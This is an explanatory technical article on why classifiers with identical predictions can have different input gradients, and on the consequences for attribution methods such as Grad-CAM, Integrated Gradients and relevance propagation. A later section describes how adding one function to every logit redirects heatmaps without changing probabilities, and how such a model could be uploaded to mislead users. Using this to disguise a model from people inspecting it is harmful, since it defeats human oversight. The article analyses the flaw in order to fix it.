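# Why models with the same predictions can have different gradients, and what this means for testing explanations

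## What are a model's predictions and gradients, and how do explanations use them?

A neural network classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a score for each class it can recognise. The gradient of an output at that input is a list of slopes, one for each part of the input. Each slope measures how fast the output would rise or fall if that part changed slightly. Many popular methods for explaining a classifier's decision start from this gradient and treat a steep slope as a sign that a pixel or word mattered. Two models can give the same outputs but have different gradients, because a function's value at a point does not determine its slope there. Explanations built from those gradients can then differ too.

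### From input to label

Write the input as a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For an image these are pixel values. For text, the model first swaps each token (a word or a piece of one) for a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the slopes refer to the entries of those vectors. The network turns $x$ into one raw score per class, the logit $f_c(x)$ for class $c$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities,

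$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}},$$

which are all positive and sum to one. The label is the class with the highest logit. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the highest probability.

People use "prediction" for any of these outputs, so whether two models make the same prediction depends on which output is meant. If one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, both produce the same label even though their probabilities differ.

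With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives the probability of one class, and the other class has probability $1 - \sigma(z)$. This is softmax with the second logit fixed at zero.

### Slopes and the backward pass

The input gradient of an output $f$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives,

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

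The logit gradient is the set of slopes of a logit with respect to the input, and the probability gradient is the same for a probability. The loss gradient is the same for the training loss, the number that training is meant to lower. For a classifier, this loss is usually $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. All three gradients are computed with the weights held fixed. A parameter gradient instead measures how the loss or output responds to each weight, with the input held fixed. Training uses parameter gradients to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

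Software finds these slopes by automatic differentiation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at the point $(2, 5)$. The forward pass evaluates the formula one operation at a time and stores the intermediate results, which are 0.693 for the logarithm, 10 for the product and −0.959 for the sine. These combine to give $y = 11.652$. The backward pass starts at $y$ with a slope of 1 and works back to the inputs, using a fixed derivative rule for each operation. Following the chain rule, it multiplies the derivatives along each route between $y$ and an input, then adds the products. The input $x_1$ affects $y$ through the logarithm, which contributes $1/x_1 = 0.5$, and through the product, which contributes $x_2 = 5$, so its slope is 5.5. The slope for $x_2$ is $x_1 - \cos x_2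 \approx 1.72$.

One backward pass computes the slopes for all inputs, however many there are. According to Baydin and colleagues, this usually takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function. The pass that computes the parameter gradient during training can also compute the input gradient. The software uses only the stored values and the rule for each operation, and never compares the outputs at two neighbouring inputs.

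### A model small enough to differentiate by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in some standard unit, with the logit

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1.$$

For an applicant with $x = (1.5, 1)$, the logit is 1, the probability of approval is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and the label is "approve". The logit gradient is the pair of weights, $(2, -1)$, which is the same for every applicant. The probability gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, $p(1-p) = 0.197$. If "approve" is also the correct label, the loss is $-\log p$ and its slope with respect to the logit $z$ is $p - 1 = -0.269$.

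| Gradient | Slope of | With respect to | Value for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | $z$ | income, debt | (2, −1) |
| Probability gradient | $p$ | income, debt | (0.393, −0.197) |
| Loss gradient | $-\log p$ | income, debt | (−0.538, 0.269) |
| Parameter gradient | $-\log p$ | two weights, constant term | (−0.403, −0.269, −0.269) |

The loss gradient has the opposite signs to the probability gradient because a higher probability of the correct label means a lower loss. A gradient gives the slope at one point, so it only approximates the effect of moving away from that point. Based on the probability gradient, raising income by 0.1 should add 0.039 to the probability, but the actual increase is 0.037 because the sigmoid is curved.

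In this model the three input gradients agree on the relative importance of income and debt, but their sizes can differ greatly. At a logit of 10 the factor $p(1-p)$ falls to about 0.00005, so the probability gradient nearly vanishes while the logit gradient stays at $(2, -1)$. With more than two classes, the probability of a class can also rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore used logits when they generated images to maximise a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Differentiating before the softmax is now the usual convention for explanations, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues note in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020).

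Multiplying each slope of the logit by the matching input value gives $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ for income and $-1 \times 1 = -1$ for debt. These add to 2, which is the logit without its constant term of −1. The gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to income, while the product measures how much income contributes to it, compared with an income of zero.

### Turning gradients into attributions

An attribution is a list of scores for how much each component of an input mattered to an output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey dozens of ways to compute these scores and argue that every method depends on some choice about what importance means, such as which reference input to compare against. The methods below differ in that choice.

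**Plain gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues began from the linear case, where the size of a weight shows the importance of its pixel, and carried the idea over to deep networks by approximating the network with a linear function near the image. Their saliency map is

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

with the largest value across the colour channels standing for each pixel. The maps do carry information about where objects are. Boxes drawn from them, using a network that had seen only image labels in training, reached a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner.

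**Gradient times input** gives each feature the score $x_i \, \partial f_c / \partial x_i$, as in the lender's example. A feature coded as zero therefore scores zero however much the classifier relies on it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a black ball on a white background, where black is coded as zero. Work on text often uses a related method. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) take the absolute value of the dot product of each token's embedding with the loss gradient at that token, then divide by the total over all tokens so that the scores sum to one.

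**Integrated Gradients.** A slope at the input can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the function climbs from 0 to 1, but it levels off at $x = 1$, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Their remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from there to $x$:

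$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the total change in the function. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the lender's applicant, with a baseline of zero income and zero debt, the method applied to the probability assigns 0.693 to income and −0.231 to debt, which sum to the rise from 0.269 to 0.731. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

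**SmoothGrad.** Raw saliency maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes themselves fluctuate over tiny distances, and they tracked one pixel's slopes while shifting an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The slopes changed markedly, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. They therefore average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input,

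$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

and found little visible gain beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, having no ground truth to compare with, so the cleaner pictures are weak evidence of greater accuracy. The average does have an exact meaning, which Sarpong and Commey spell out: in expectation it is the gradient of a blurred version of the model. A common variant that averages absolute values loses this property.

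**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, holds in its later layers a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the logit over the $Z$ cells of each map $A^k$ to get a weight, then adds up the maps with those weights and keeps the positive part:

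$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they mainly used, which software then stretches over the image.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** This method also runs backward through the network, but it passes back shares of the output instead of slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output value itself as the "relevance" of the final neuron. Each neuron $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

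$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. The total stays constant from layer to layer. For the lender's applicant, income contributed 3 and debt −1, so the logit of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. Practical versions alter the rule to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

Two other well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, can work without gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches parts of the input off at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, with more weight on samples close to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores a feature by how much the expected output changes when that feature becomes known,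 averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Kernel SHAP, one version of the method, needs only the model's outputs, while another, Deep SHAP, passes values backward through the network.

### Why researchers considered gradients faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reaches its output, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Wang and colleagues list three reasons why gradients had a better reputation on this score than the alternatives. They depend on all of the model's parameters, whereas a picture of the attention weights in a language model, for instance, shows a single layer. For a linear model they are exact, as the lender's logit shows. And near any given input they closely approximate the model, because for a small change $\delta$ in the input of a smooth function

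$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla_x f(x) \cdot \delta.$$

Some researchers trusted gradients enough to use them as the yardstick for judging other explanations.

The third reason is probably the strongest, since it applies to deep networks and anyone can check it by changing the input slightly. But it leaves open how far from the input the approximation holds, and the rapidly fluctuating gradients that Smilkov and colleagues recorded suggest that this distance can be very short for an image classifier. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a quantity can depend on every weight and still be a poor guide to what those weights do.

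The approximation also separates the value from the slope, which are easy to confuse. The value, $f(x)$, is what the forward pass returns and what a user sees as the prediction. The slope, $\nabla_x f(x)$, affects the output only when the input changes. For the applicant above, the value is 1 and the slope is $(2, -1)$. A model whose logit was just $x_2$ would also return 1 for this applicant, but its slope would be $(0, 1)$ and its output would not depend on income.

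## How different can gradients be when outputs agree?

The lender's logit and the alternative logit $x_2$ agree for that one applicant but differ as soon as the income changes. At an income of 1.6, the lender's logit is 1.2 and the alternative is still 1. If the two had also agreed at every nearby point, their slopes would have been equal, regardless of how the models worked internally.

### Agreement throughout a neighbourhood

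Suppose two functions $f$ and $g$ have equal values at every point within some distance $r$ of an input $x$. The distance can be tiny. Their difference $h = f - g$ is then zero throughout that region. The slope of $h$ with respect to input component $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{s \to 0} \frac{h(x + s u_i) - h(x)}{s},$$

where $u_i$ is a step of length one in that component. Once $s$ is smaller than $r$, both terms on top are zero, so the limit is zero. The slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes, and therefore $\nabla_x f(x) = \nabla_x g(x)$.

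This argument applies only where the slope exists. A ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, so the software returns a value set by convention there. The argument also concerns the function's true gradient, and a programmer can change the backward pass so that the software returns something else. Apart from these two exceptions, models whose predictions agree can have different input gradients at a point only if their outputs are not equal throughout a neighbourhood of that point.

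### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues turned this fact into a requirement for explanation methods. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if the networks compute them differently. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives such networks identical attributions. They require this because a network may have more weights than its function needs. Two settings of the weights can then produce the same function, and training can arrive at either by chance, which they think should not affect the explanation. Sarpong and Commey still list the requirement among the field's standard axioms.

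The gradient meets it because of the chain rule. If an output $f$ depends on an input $x$ through some intermediate quantity $v$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\cdot\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}.$$

The backward pass computes the right-hand side, but $v$ does not appear on the left, so any other correct route through the network gives the same number. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use only input gradients and the inputs, so they also have this property.

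Layer-wise relevance propagation can give different attributions for programs that compute the same function, as the lender's model shows. The one-step formula $z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ gave income a relevance of 1.5 and debt −0.5. A program could also compute the same logit in two steps, first $v = 2x_1 - 1$ and then $z = v - x_2$. For the same applicant, $v$ is 2 and $z$ is again 1. The method then divides this 1 in proportion to 2 and −1, so income gets 2 and debt gets −1. The two programs give the same output for every possible applicant, and both have the gradient $(2, -1)$. Their attributions differ because the two-step version assigns the constant −1 entirely to income. Sundararajan and colleagues trace such failures to the use of finite changes instead of slopes, because the chain rule does not generally hold for finite changes.

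Kim (2026) confirms in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that, in current language and vision models, changing the weights without changing the function leaves the input gradients the same but can rescale the parameter gradients arbitrarily.

Implementation invariance is a weaker guarantee than its name suggests, because it applies only to networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. Separately trained networks hardly ever meet this condition. If two networks' outputs differ by even a billionth, an invariant method may still give them completely different attributions.

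### Six kinds of agreement

When people say two models make "the same" predictions, they usually mean one of the weaker kinds of agreement. In the table, "values" are the values of the output being differentiated, such as a logit. The data manifold is a surface in input space, and researchers assume that real inputs lie on or near it.

| The models have | What this fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
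| The same label on every input | Where the decision boundary lies | Nearly the whole gradient at inputs off the boundary |
| The same probabilities on every input | Probability gradients and loss gradients | Logit gradients, up to a shift common to all classes |
| The same values on a finite sample | The values at those points | The whole gradient at every input, including the sampled ones |
| The same values on the data manifold | Slopes along the surface | Slopes in directions that leave the surface |
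| The same values within a tolerance $e$, everywhere | Average slopes over a distance $L$, to within $2e/L$ | The slope at any single point |
| The same values everywhere | All true input gradients | Parameter gradients, and attributions from methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation |

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved that a classifier's labels barely constrain its gradients away from the decision boundary. They start with any two-class classifier that decides by the sign of a score, and any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. They then build a second classifier that gives the same label as the first on every input, but whose gradient equals that of the unrelated function everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

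For the lender, the unrelated function could be a smooth curve $a$ that depends only on the applicant's age and stays between −1 and 1. Let the new score be $a + 2$ where the old logit is positive and $a - 2$ where it is negative. Adding a constant does not change a slope, so for nearly all applicants the gradient is now zero for income and debt and non-zero for age, even though age does not affect any label. Income and debt still decide every label, through a steep rise of about 4 in the score inside the strip, but the gradient at a typical applicant does not reflect that rise.

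Black and colleagues also compared real models that differed only in their random starting weights or in a single training example. On German Credit, a dataset for predicting credit risk, models with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. They take this as a sign that what their theorem describes happens in practice. That is probably too strong, because models with similar accuracy can still label many applicants differently, and their functions then differ in more than their gradients. The result does show that explanations can change a great deal when a model is retrained with such small changes.

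**Probabilities.** Equal probabilities leave only the logit gradients free, because softmax ignores any amount added to all the logits at once.

**Finite samples.** A test set, however large, consists of separate points with gaps between them. Take a model $f$ with one input, a test point $x_0$, and a smooth function $\varphi$ that equals 1 close to $x_0$ and falls to 0 before the nearest other test point. The model

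$$g(x) = f(x) + k\,(x - x_0)\,\varphi(x)$$

has the same value as $f$ at every test point, including $x_0$, but its slope at $x_0$ is larger by $k$. More test points only mean that $\varphi$ has to be narrower.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use this kind of local change to study what someone can learn from a gradient if they know only that the model belongs to some broad class of functions. They compare all functions in the class that have the observed value at $x_0$ with those that also have the observed gradient there. They call the gradient informative if, with probability above zero over a random sample of other inputs, knowing it rules out some pattern of values on that sample. The gradient rules out nothing for the class of all differentiable functions or the class of all polynomials, even if the user receives gradients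 at any finite number of inputs.

**The data manifold.** The lender's two logits agree along a line, since $2x_1 - x_2 - 1 = x_2$ whenever income exceeds debt by 0.5. If all real applicants lay on that line, the models would agree on all of them. Raising income and debt together by 0.1 moves along the line, and both logits rise by 0.1. Raising income alone leaves the line, and there the slopes are 2 and 0. If the manifold assumption is right, image data occupy a far thinner part of their input space, so models that agree on the data can have different slopes in many more directions.

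### A small wave with a steep slope

Two trained networks rarely return exactly the same numbers, so in practice "the same output" tends to mean the same within a tolerance. Compare

$$f(x) = 2x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 2x + 0.001\sin(10000x).$$

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the outputs never differ by more than 0.001. The slope of $f$ is 2 everywhere, while the slope of $g$ is $2 + 10\cos(10000x)$, which is 12 at $x = 0$. The wave repeats about every 0.0006, and the slope of $g$ varies between 12 and −8 within each repeat. It is negative at about 44% of inputs. Anyone who read the gradient at one of those inputs would conclude that raising $x$ lowers the output, although the output climbs steadily on any scale larger than the wave.

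The example is a special case of one that *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) applies to the training loss. Adding $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ but can change its slope by $m\varepsilon$, and $m$ can be arbitrarily large. If the sine acts on the sum of all $D$ input components, every component's slope can change by $m\varepsilon$ at once. The total change in slope can then reach $m\varepsilon D$, which grows with the number of inputs, while the loss still changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

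Srinivas and Fleuret add that a loss gradient can be distorted even without a fast wave. When a model is very confident of the correct class, its loss gradient is already close to zero, so a small, fairly smooth disturbance can outweigh it. The randomness of training might leave such a disturbance.

The sine wave example proves only that a tolerance on output differences does not by itself limit how much gradients can differ. Ordinary training would not be expected to produce a perfect sine wave, but real image classifiers do seem to have a milder version of the problem, as the fluctuating gradients that prompted SmoothGrad suggest.

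### Average slopes stay close

A wave of height 0.001 cannot keep climbing at a slope of 10 for long, because it would leave the tolerance. The average slope of a function over an interval of length $L$ is the change in its value divided by $L$. If $f$ and $g$ agree within $e$ at both ends of the interval, their changes in value differ by at most $2e$, so

$$\left|\frac{f(x+L)-f(x)}{L} - \frac{g(x+L)-g(x)}{L}\right| \le \frac{2e}{L}.$$

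With $e = 0.001$, the average slopes can differ by 0.002 over a distance of 1, by 0.02 over a distance of 0.1, and by 2 over a distance of 0.001. The wavy function has an average slope of 2.008 from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.1$, although its slope at $x = 0$ is 12.

Some explanation methods average gradients, and whether this result helps them depends on the directions in which they average. Integrated Gradients averages along a single line. With one input variable, its attribution is the change in the output from the baseline to the input, so it can shift by at most $2e$. With several variables, this bound holds only for the sum of the attributions. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10000(x_1 - x_2))$ to any model changes its output by at most 0.001. On the path from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so the added term is zero, but its slope is 10 with respect to $x_1$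 and −10 with respect to $x_2$. The added term therefore raises the attribution for $x_1$ by 10 and lowers the attribution for $x_2$ by 10.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noise in all directions, which limits how much they can differ between models with similar outputs. If two models agree within $e$ everywhere and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradients of their blurred versions differ in length by at most about $0.8e/\sigma$. For $e = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 0.008. This limit applies to the exact average, but software uses a finite number of noisy copies. With 50 copies of the one-input wave, the random error in the slope would still be around 1, when the true slope is 2.

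### Limiting the curvature

The wave's slope must change direction thousands of times per unit of distance. If the slopes of both models can change only slowly, a large gap between those slopes will last long enough to make the outputs diverge. A gradient-Lipschitz bound limits how fast a gradient can change from one input to a nearby one. If the bound is $b$, moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the gradient by at most $bt$.

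Let $h(t)$ be the difference between the two outputs at distance $t$ along a short straight segment through the input, with the input at $t = 0$. Suppose the outputs differ by at most $e$ on the segment. Each model's slope changes at rate at most $b$, so the slope of the difference, $h'$, changes at rate at most $2b$.

Now look at the stretch from $-s$ to $s$, which has length $2s$. By the previous result, the average of $h'$ over it is at most $2e/(2s) = e/s$ in size. At a distance $t$ from the input, $h'$ differs from its value at the input by at most $2b|t|$, and the average of $2b|t|$ over the stretch is $bs$. Putting the two together gives

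$$|h'(0)| \le \frac{e}{s} + bs.$$

A short stretch makes the first term large and a long one makes the second term large. The best choice is $s = \sqrt{e/b}$, where the two are equal, and the result is

$$|h'(0)| \le 2\sqrt{eb}.$$

This is a form of Landau's inequality, which Edmund Landau published in 1914. Balazard (2020), in *Autour d'un problème extrémal étudié par Edmund Landau*, presents it as the question of how fast a particle can travel if it must stay inside a short interval and its acceleration is limited. A particle moving too fast could not brake before leaving the interval. Balazard also constructs functions from arcs of parabolas that reach the bound on speed exactly, so the bound cannot be lowered without further assumptions.

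| Tolerance $e$ | Limit $b$ | Largest gap in slope at the input | Reach of the segment to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.0063 | 0.0032 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.0032 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 20 | 0.0001 |

The last row describes the wave, whose slope changes at a rate of up to $0.001 \times 10000^2 = 100{,}000$. The actual gradient gap of 10 is within the limit of 20. Because the limit contains a square root, outputs must agree a hundred times more closely to reduce it tenfold. The limit also assumes that the input has room on both sides. At the end of a segment it is weaker, about 0.09 instead of 0.063 in the first row.

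Günther and colleagues reach the same condition by asking when a gradient is informative. In their framework, a gradient is informative if both its size and how fast it changes are capped. A cap on size alone is not enough, because the model can still bend sharply within a tiny region. They prove this for tabular data, and they describe being informative as necessary but far from sufficient for an explanation to be useful. Landau's inequality gives the size of the effect, which their definition does not specify.

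The bound is hard to apply to a real network. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks, where the slope jumps, so it has no finite $b$. A developer can replace the ReLU with a smooth version called softplus, but $b$ may still be very large. Srinivas and Fleuret used softplus in their experiments because they needed second derivatives. The bound also covers only the slope along the segment. Bounding the whole gradient requires the outputs to agree along segments in every direction, and for a photograph, most of those directions lead to images that no camera would produce.

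Finally, the limit is an absolute number, so it can be too loose to be useful where gradients are small. At a logit of 10, the lender's probability gradient has a length of about 0.0001, so a guarantee of 0.063 is worthless. With $b = 1$, the two models' probabilities would have to agree within 2.6 billionths for the possible error to be as small as the gradient.

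## Why can logit gradients change while probabilities stay the same?

The sine wave changed a model's slopes while changing its output only slightly. In a classifier that ends in softmax, the logit gradients can change completely while the probabilities stay exactly the same on every input. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that a single logit, or its gradient, means nothing on its own.

### Adding one function to every logit

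Take a classifier with logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ and add the same function $g(x)$ to each of them. The new probability of class $c$ is

$$\tilde p_c = \frac{e^{f_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{f_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{f_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{f_k}} = p_c.$$

The value of $g$ can differ from input to input, as long as it is the same for every class. The loss, $-\log p_c$, depends only on the probabilities, so it stays the same too. Since the probabilities and the loss are unchanged at every input, their gradients are also unchanged.

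The chain rule shows how $g$ cancels. In terms of the logits, the loss for the correct class $c$ is $-f_c + \log \sum_k e^{f_k}$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = -\nabla_x f_c + \sum_k p_k \nabla_x f_k.$$

The gradient of the negative log-probability of class $c$ is $-\nabla_x f_c + \sum_k p_k \nabla_x f_k$. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit contributes $-\nabla_x g$ to the first term. It contributes $+\nabla_x g$ to the second, because the probabilities $p_k$ sum to one. The two contributions cancel, so this gradient stays the same. The gradient of the logit $f_c$ has no second term to cancel the change, so it becomes $\nabla_x f_c + \nabla_x g$.

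Because $g$ can be any function, a developer can turn the logit of any one class into any function $h$ by choosing $g = h - f_c$. This adds $\nabla g$ to the gradient of every logit, so the differences between the gradients don't change. The probabilities determine the differences between the logits, since $f_c - f_k = \log(p_c/p_k)$, so adding the same function to every logit is the only way to change the logits while keeping every probability the same.

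For example, the lender's model could have two logits, $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ for "approve" and 0 for "decline". An applicant with income $x_1 = 2$, debt $x_2 = 1$ and shoe size $x_3 = 1$ gets logits of 2 and 0, since the model does not use shoe size. We then change the model by adding $5x_3$ to both logits.

| Quantity | Original model | With $5x_3$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (approve, decline) | 2, 0 | 7, 5 |
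| Probability of approval | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Gradient of the "approve" logit | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 5) |
| Gradient of the "decline" logit | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Gradient of the difference | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.210, −0.105, 0) | (0.210, −0.105, 0) |
| Loss gradient, if "approve" is correct | (−0.238, 0.119, 0) | (−0.238, 0.119, 0) |

A saliency map of the "approve" logit would now rank shoe size first. But a larger shoe size raises both logits equally, so its two effects on the probability, +0.525 and −0.525 per unit, cancel.

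### Changing a heatmap without retraining

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to VGG19, a convolutional image classifier already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its last pooling layer outputs a coarse grid of activations. They summed the activations in the top left cell over all feature maps, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The probabilities could not change because every logit shifted by the same amount, and no weights needed retraining.

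When Lerma and Lucas ran Grad-CAM on one photograph, it highlighted the football in the original network but the upper left corner in the altered one. The altered network's heatmap for the class "maze" also highlighted that corner. When they computed heatmaps from probabilities instead, altering the network did not change them.

The paper shows only a few images, which is enough for a proof of concept. The bright spot confined to the corner is puzzling because Grad-CAM normally averages gradients over the whole grid. With that averaging, the added term should give every feature map the same extra weight and brighten every cell with high total activation, wherever it lies. The spot suggests that the paper used a version without averaging, though the heatmap would be wrong either way.

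Further training would not undo the alteration, because the loss does not depend on the added term. No error signal passes back through that term, so the weights would change exactly as they would in the original network. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could upload such a model to a public repository and that users would struggle to notice the alteration.

The last layer of an ordinary classifier can also be changed without affecting its probabilities. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a final linear layer on top of the same frozen network. The second version added the same vector to the weights of every class, so both versions give identical probabilities for every image. The researchers then placed images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class. With layer-wise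 relevance propagation, the share was 65.7% for one version and 11.9% for the other.

### Explaining probabilities or logit differences instead

The natural fix is to explain an output that $g$ cannot affect, such as a probability or the difference between two logits. Integrated Gradients needs such an output to remain implementation invariant when two networks give the same probabilities but different logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, therefore argue that Integrated Gradients should use only probabilities.

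The usual objection is that probability gradients vanish when the model is confident. Lerma and Lucas accept it for Grad-CAM, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for language models, gives it as a reason to explain logits. The probability gradient shows how serious the problem is:

$$\nabla_x p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big[\nabla_x f_c - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \nabla_x f_s\Big], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_c}.$$

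The bracket compares class $c$ with an average of its rivals, weighted by each rival's probability. Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed this contrast as an explanation in 2022, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) checked their results. Confidence affects the slopes mainly through the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, which shrinks them all by the same proportion, as in the lender's model. A plain gradient map of one image therefore gets fainter, but the ranking of its pixels stays the same.

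The objection is stronger in two situations. The first is when the top logit leads by about 17 or more, because standard 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the probability to 1 and loses part of the gradient. The second is when a method combines gradients from several inputs, because the factor differs between inputs. SmoothGrad, for example, would give more weight to noisy copies with less certain predictions. This weighting is appropriate for Integrated Gradients, because its attributions must add up to the change in probability along the path.

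Dividing by the factor leaves the bracket, which is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$. Adding $g$ does not affect the log-odds, and high confidence alone does not make their gradient vanish. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the logits, and their gradient in the lender's case is $(2, -1, 0)$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a language model's outputs to its training examples, makes the same comparison for parameter gradients. The slope of the usual loss shrinks with $1 - p_c$, while the slope of the log-odds with respect to the logits stays away from zero. Lerma and Lucas suggest the log-probability as a third option, but its gradient still contains the factor $1 - p_c$, so it does not solve the problem.

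A contrast also measures something different from a logit. It shows what favours one class over the others, so a feature that raises every logit equally scores zero. Eriksson and colleagues tested the effect on photographs of birds for which the classifier rated two species as plausible. The second choice had an average probability of 0.288 relative to the first. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second species raised this to 0.461 with maps computed from logits and to 0.759 with maps computed from probabilities. For images with one dominant class, the two kinds of map performed almost identically. Eriksson and colleagues point out that a test that measures probabilities was always likely to favour maps computed from probabilities.

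Recent work has found the same arbitrary shift in other methods. The language model GPT-2 can give its target word a raw logit of around −100. Relevance propagation splits this logit among the input words, so most of what it explains is an arbitrary offset. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) therefore starts propagation from the target logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, or from the difference between two logits. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proves that an arbitrary map can be added to the heatmaps of HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and proposes a contrastive version that removes this ambiguity.

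Gairola and colleagues instead changed the training, using binary cross-entropy for the final layer, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Raising every logit by the same amount then changes the loss, because it raises the probabilities of the wrong classes along with the right one. The grid score for relevance propagation rose from 52% to 92% on one frozen network and from 48% to 66% on another. Grad-CAM and gradient times input, however, did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

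Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, keep the softmax layer for predictions and train a second layer of this kind just to produce heatmaps. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 network, the average loss of confidence when the network was shown only the highlighted parts of bird photographs fell from 46% to 19%, but accuracy at locating objects in ImageNet photographs also fell, from 41.1% to 40.3%. The heatmaps also describe a layer that plays no part in the prediction, so they could miss a fault in the softmax layer.

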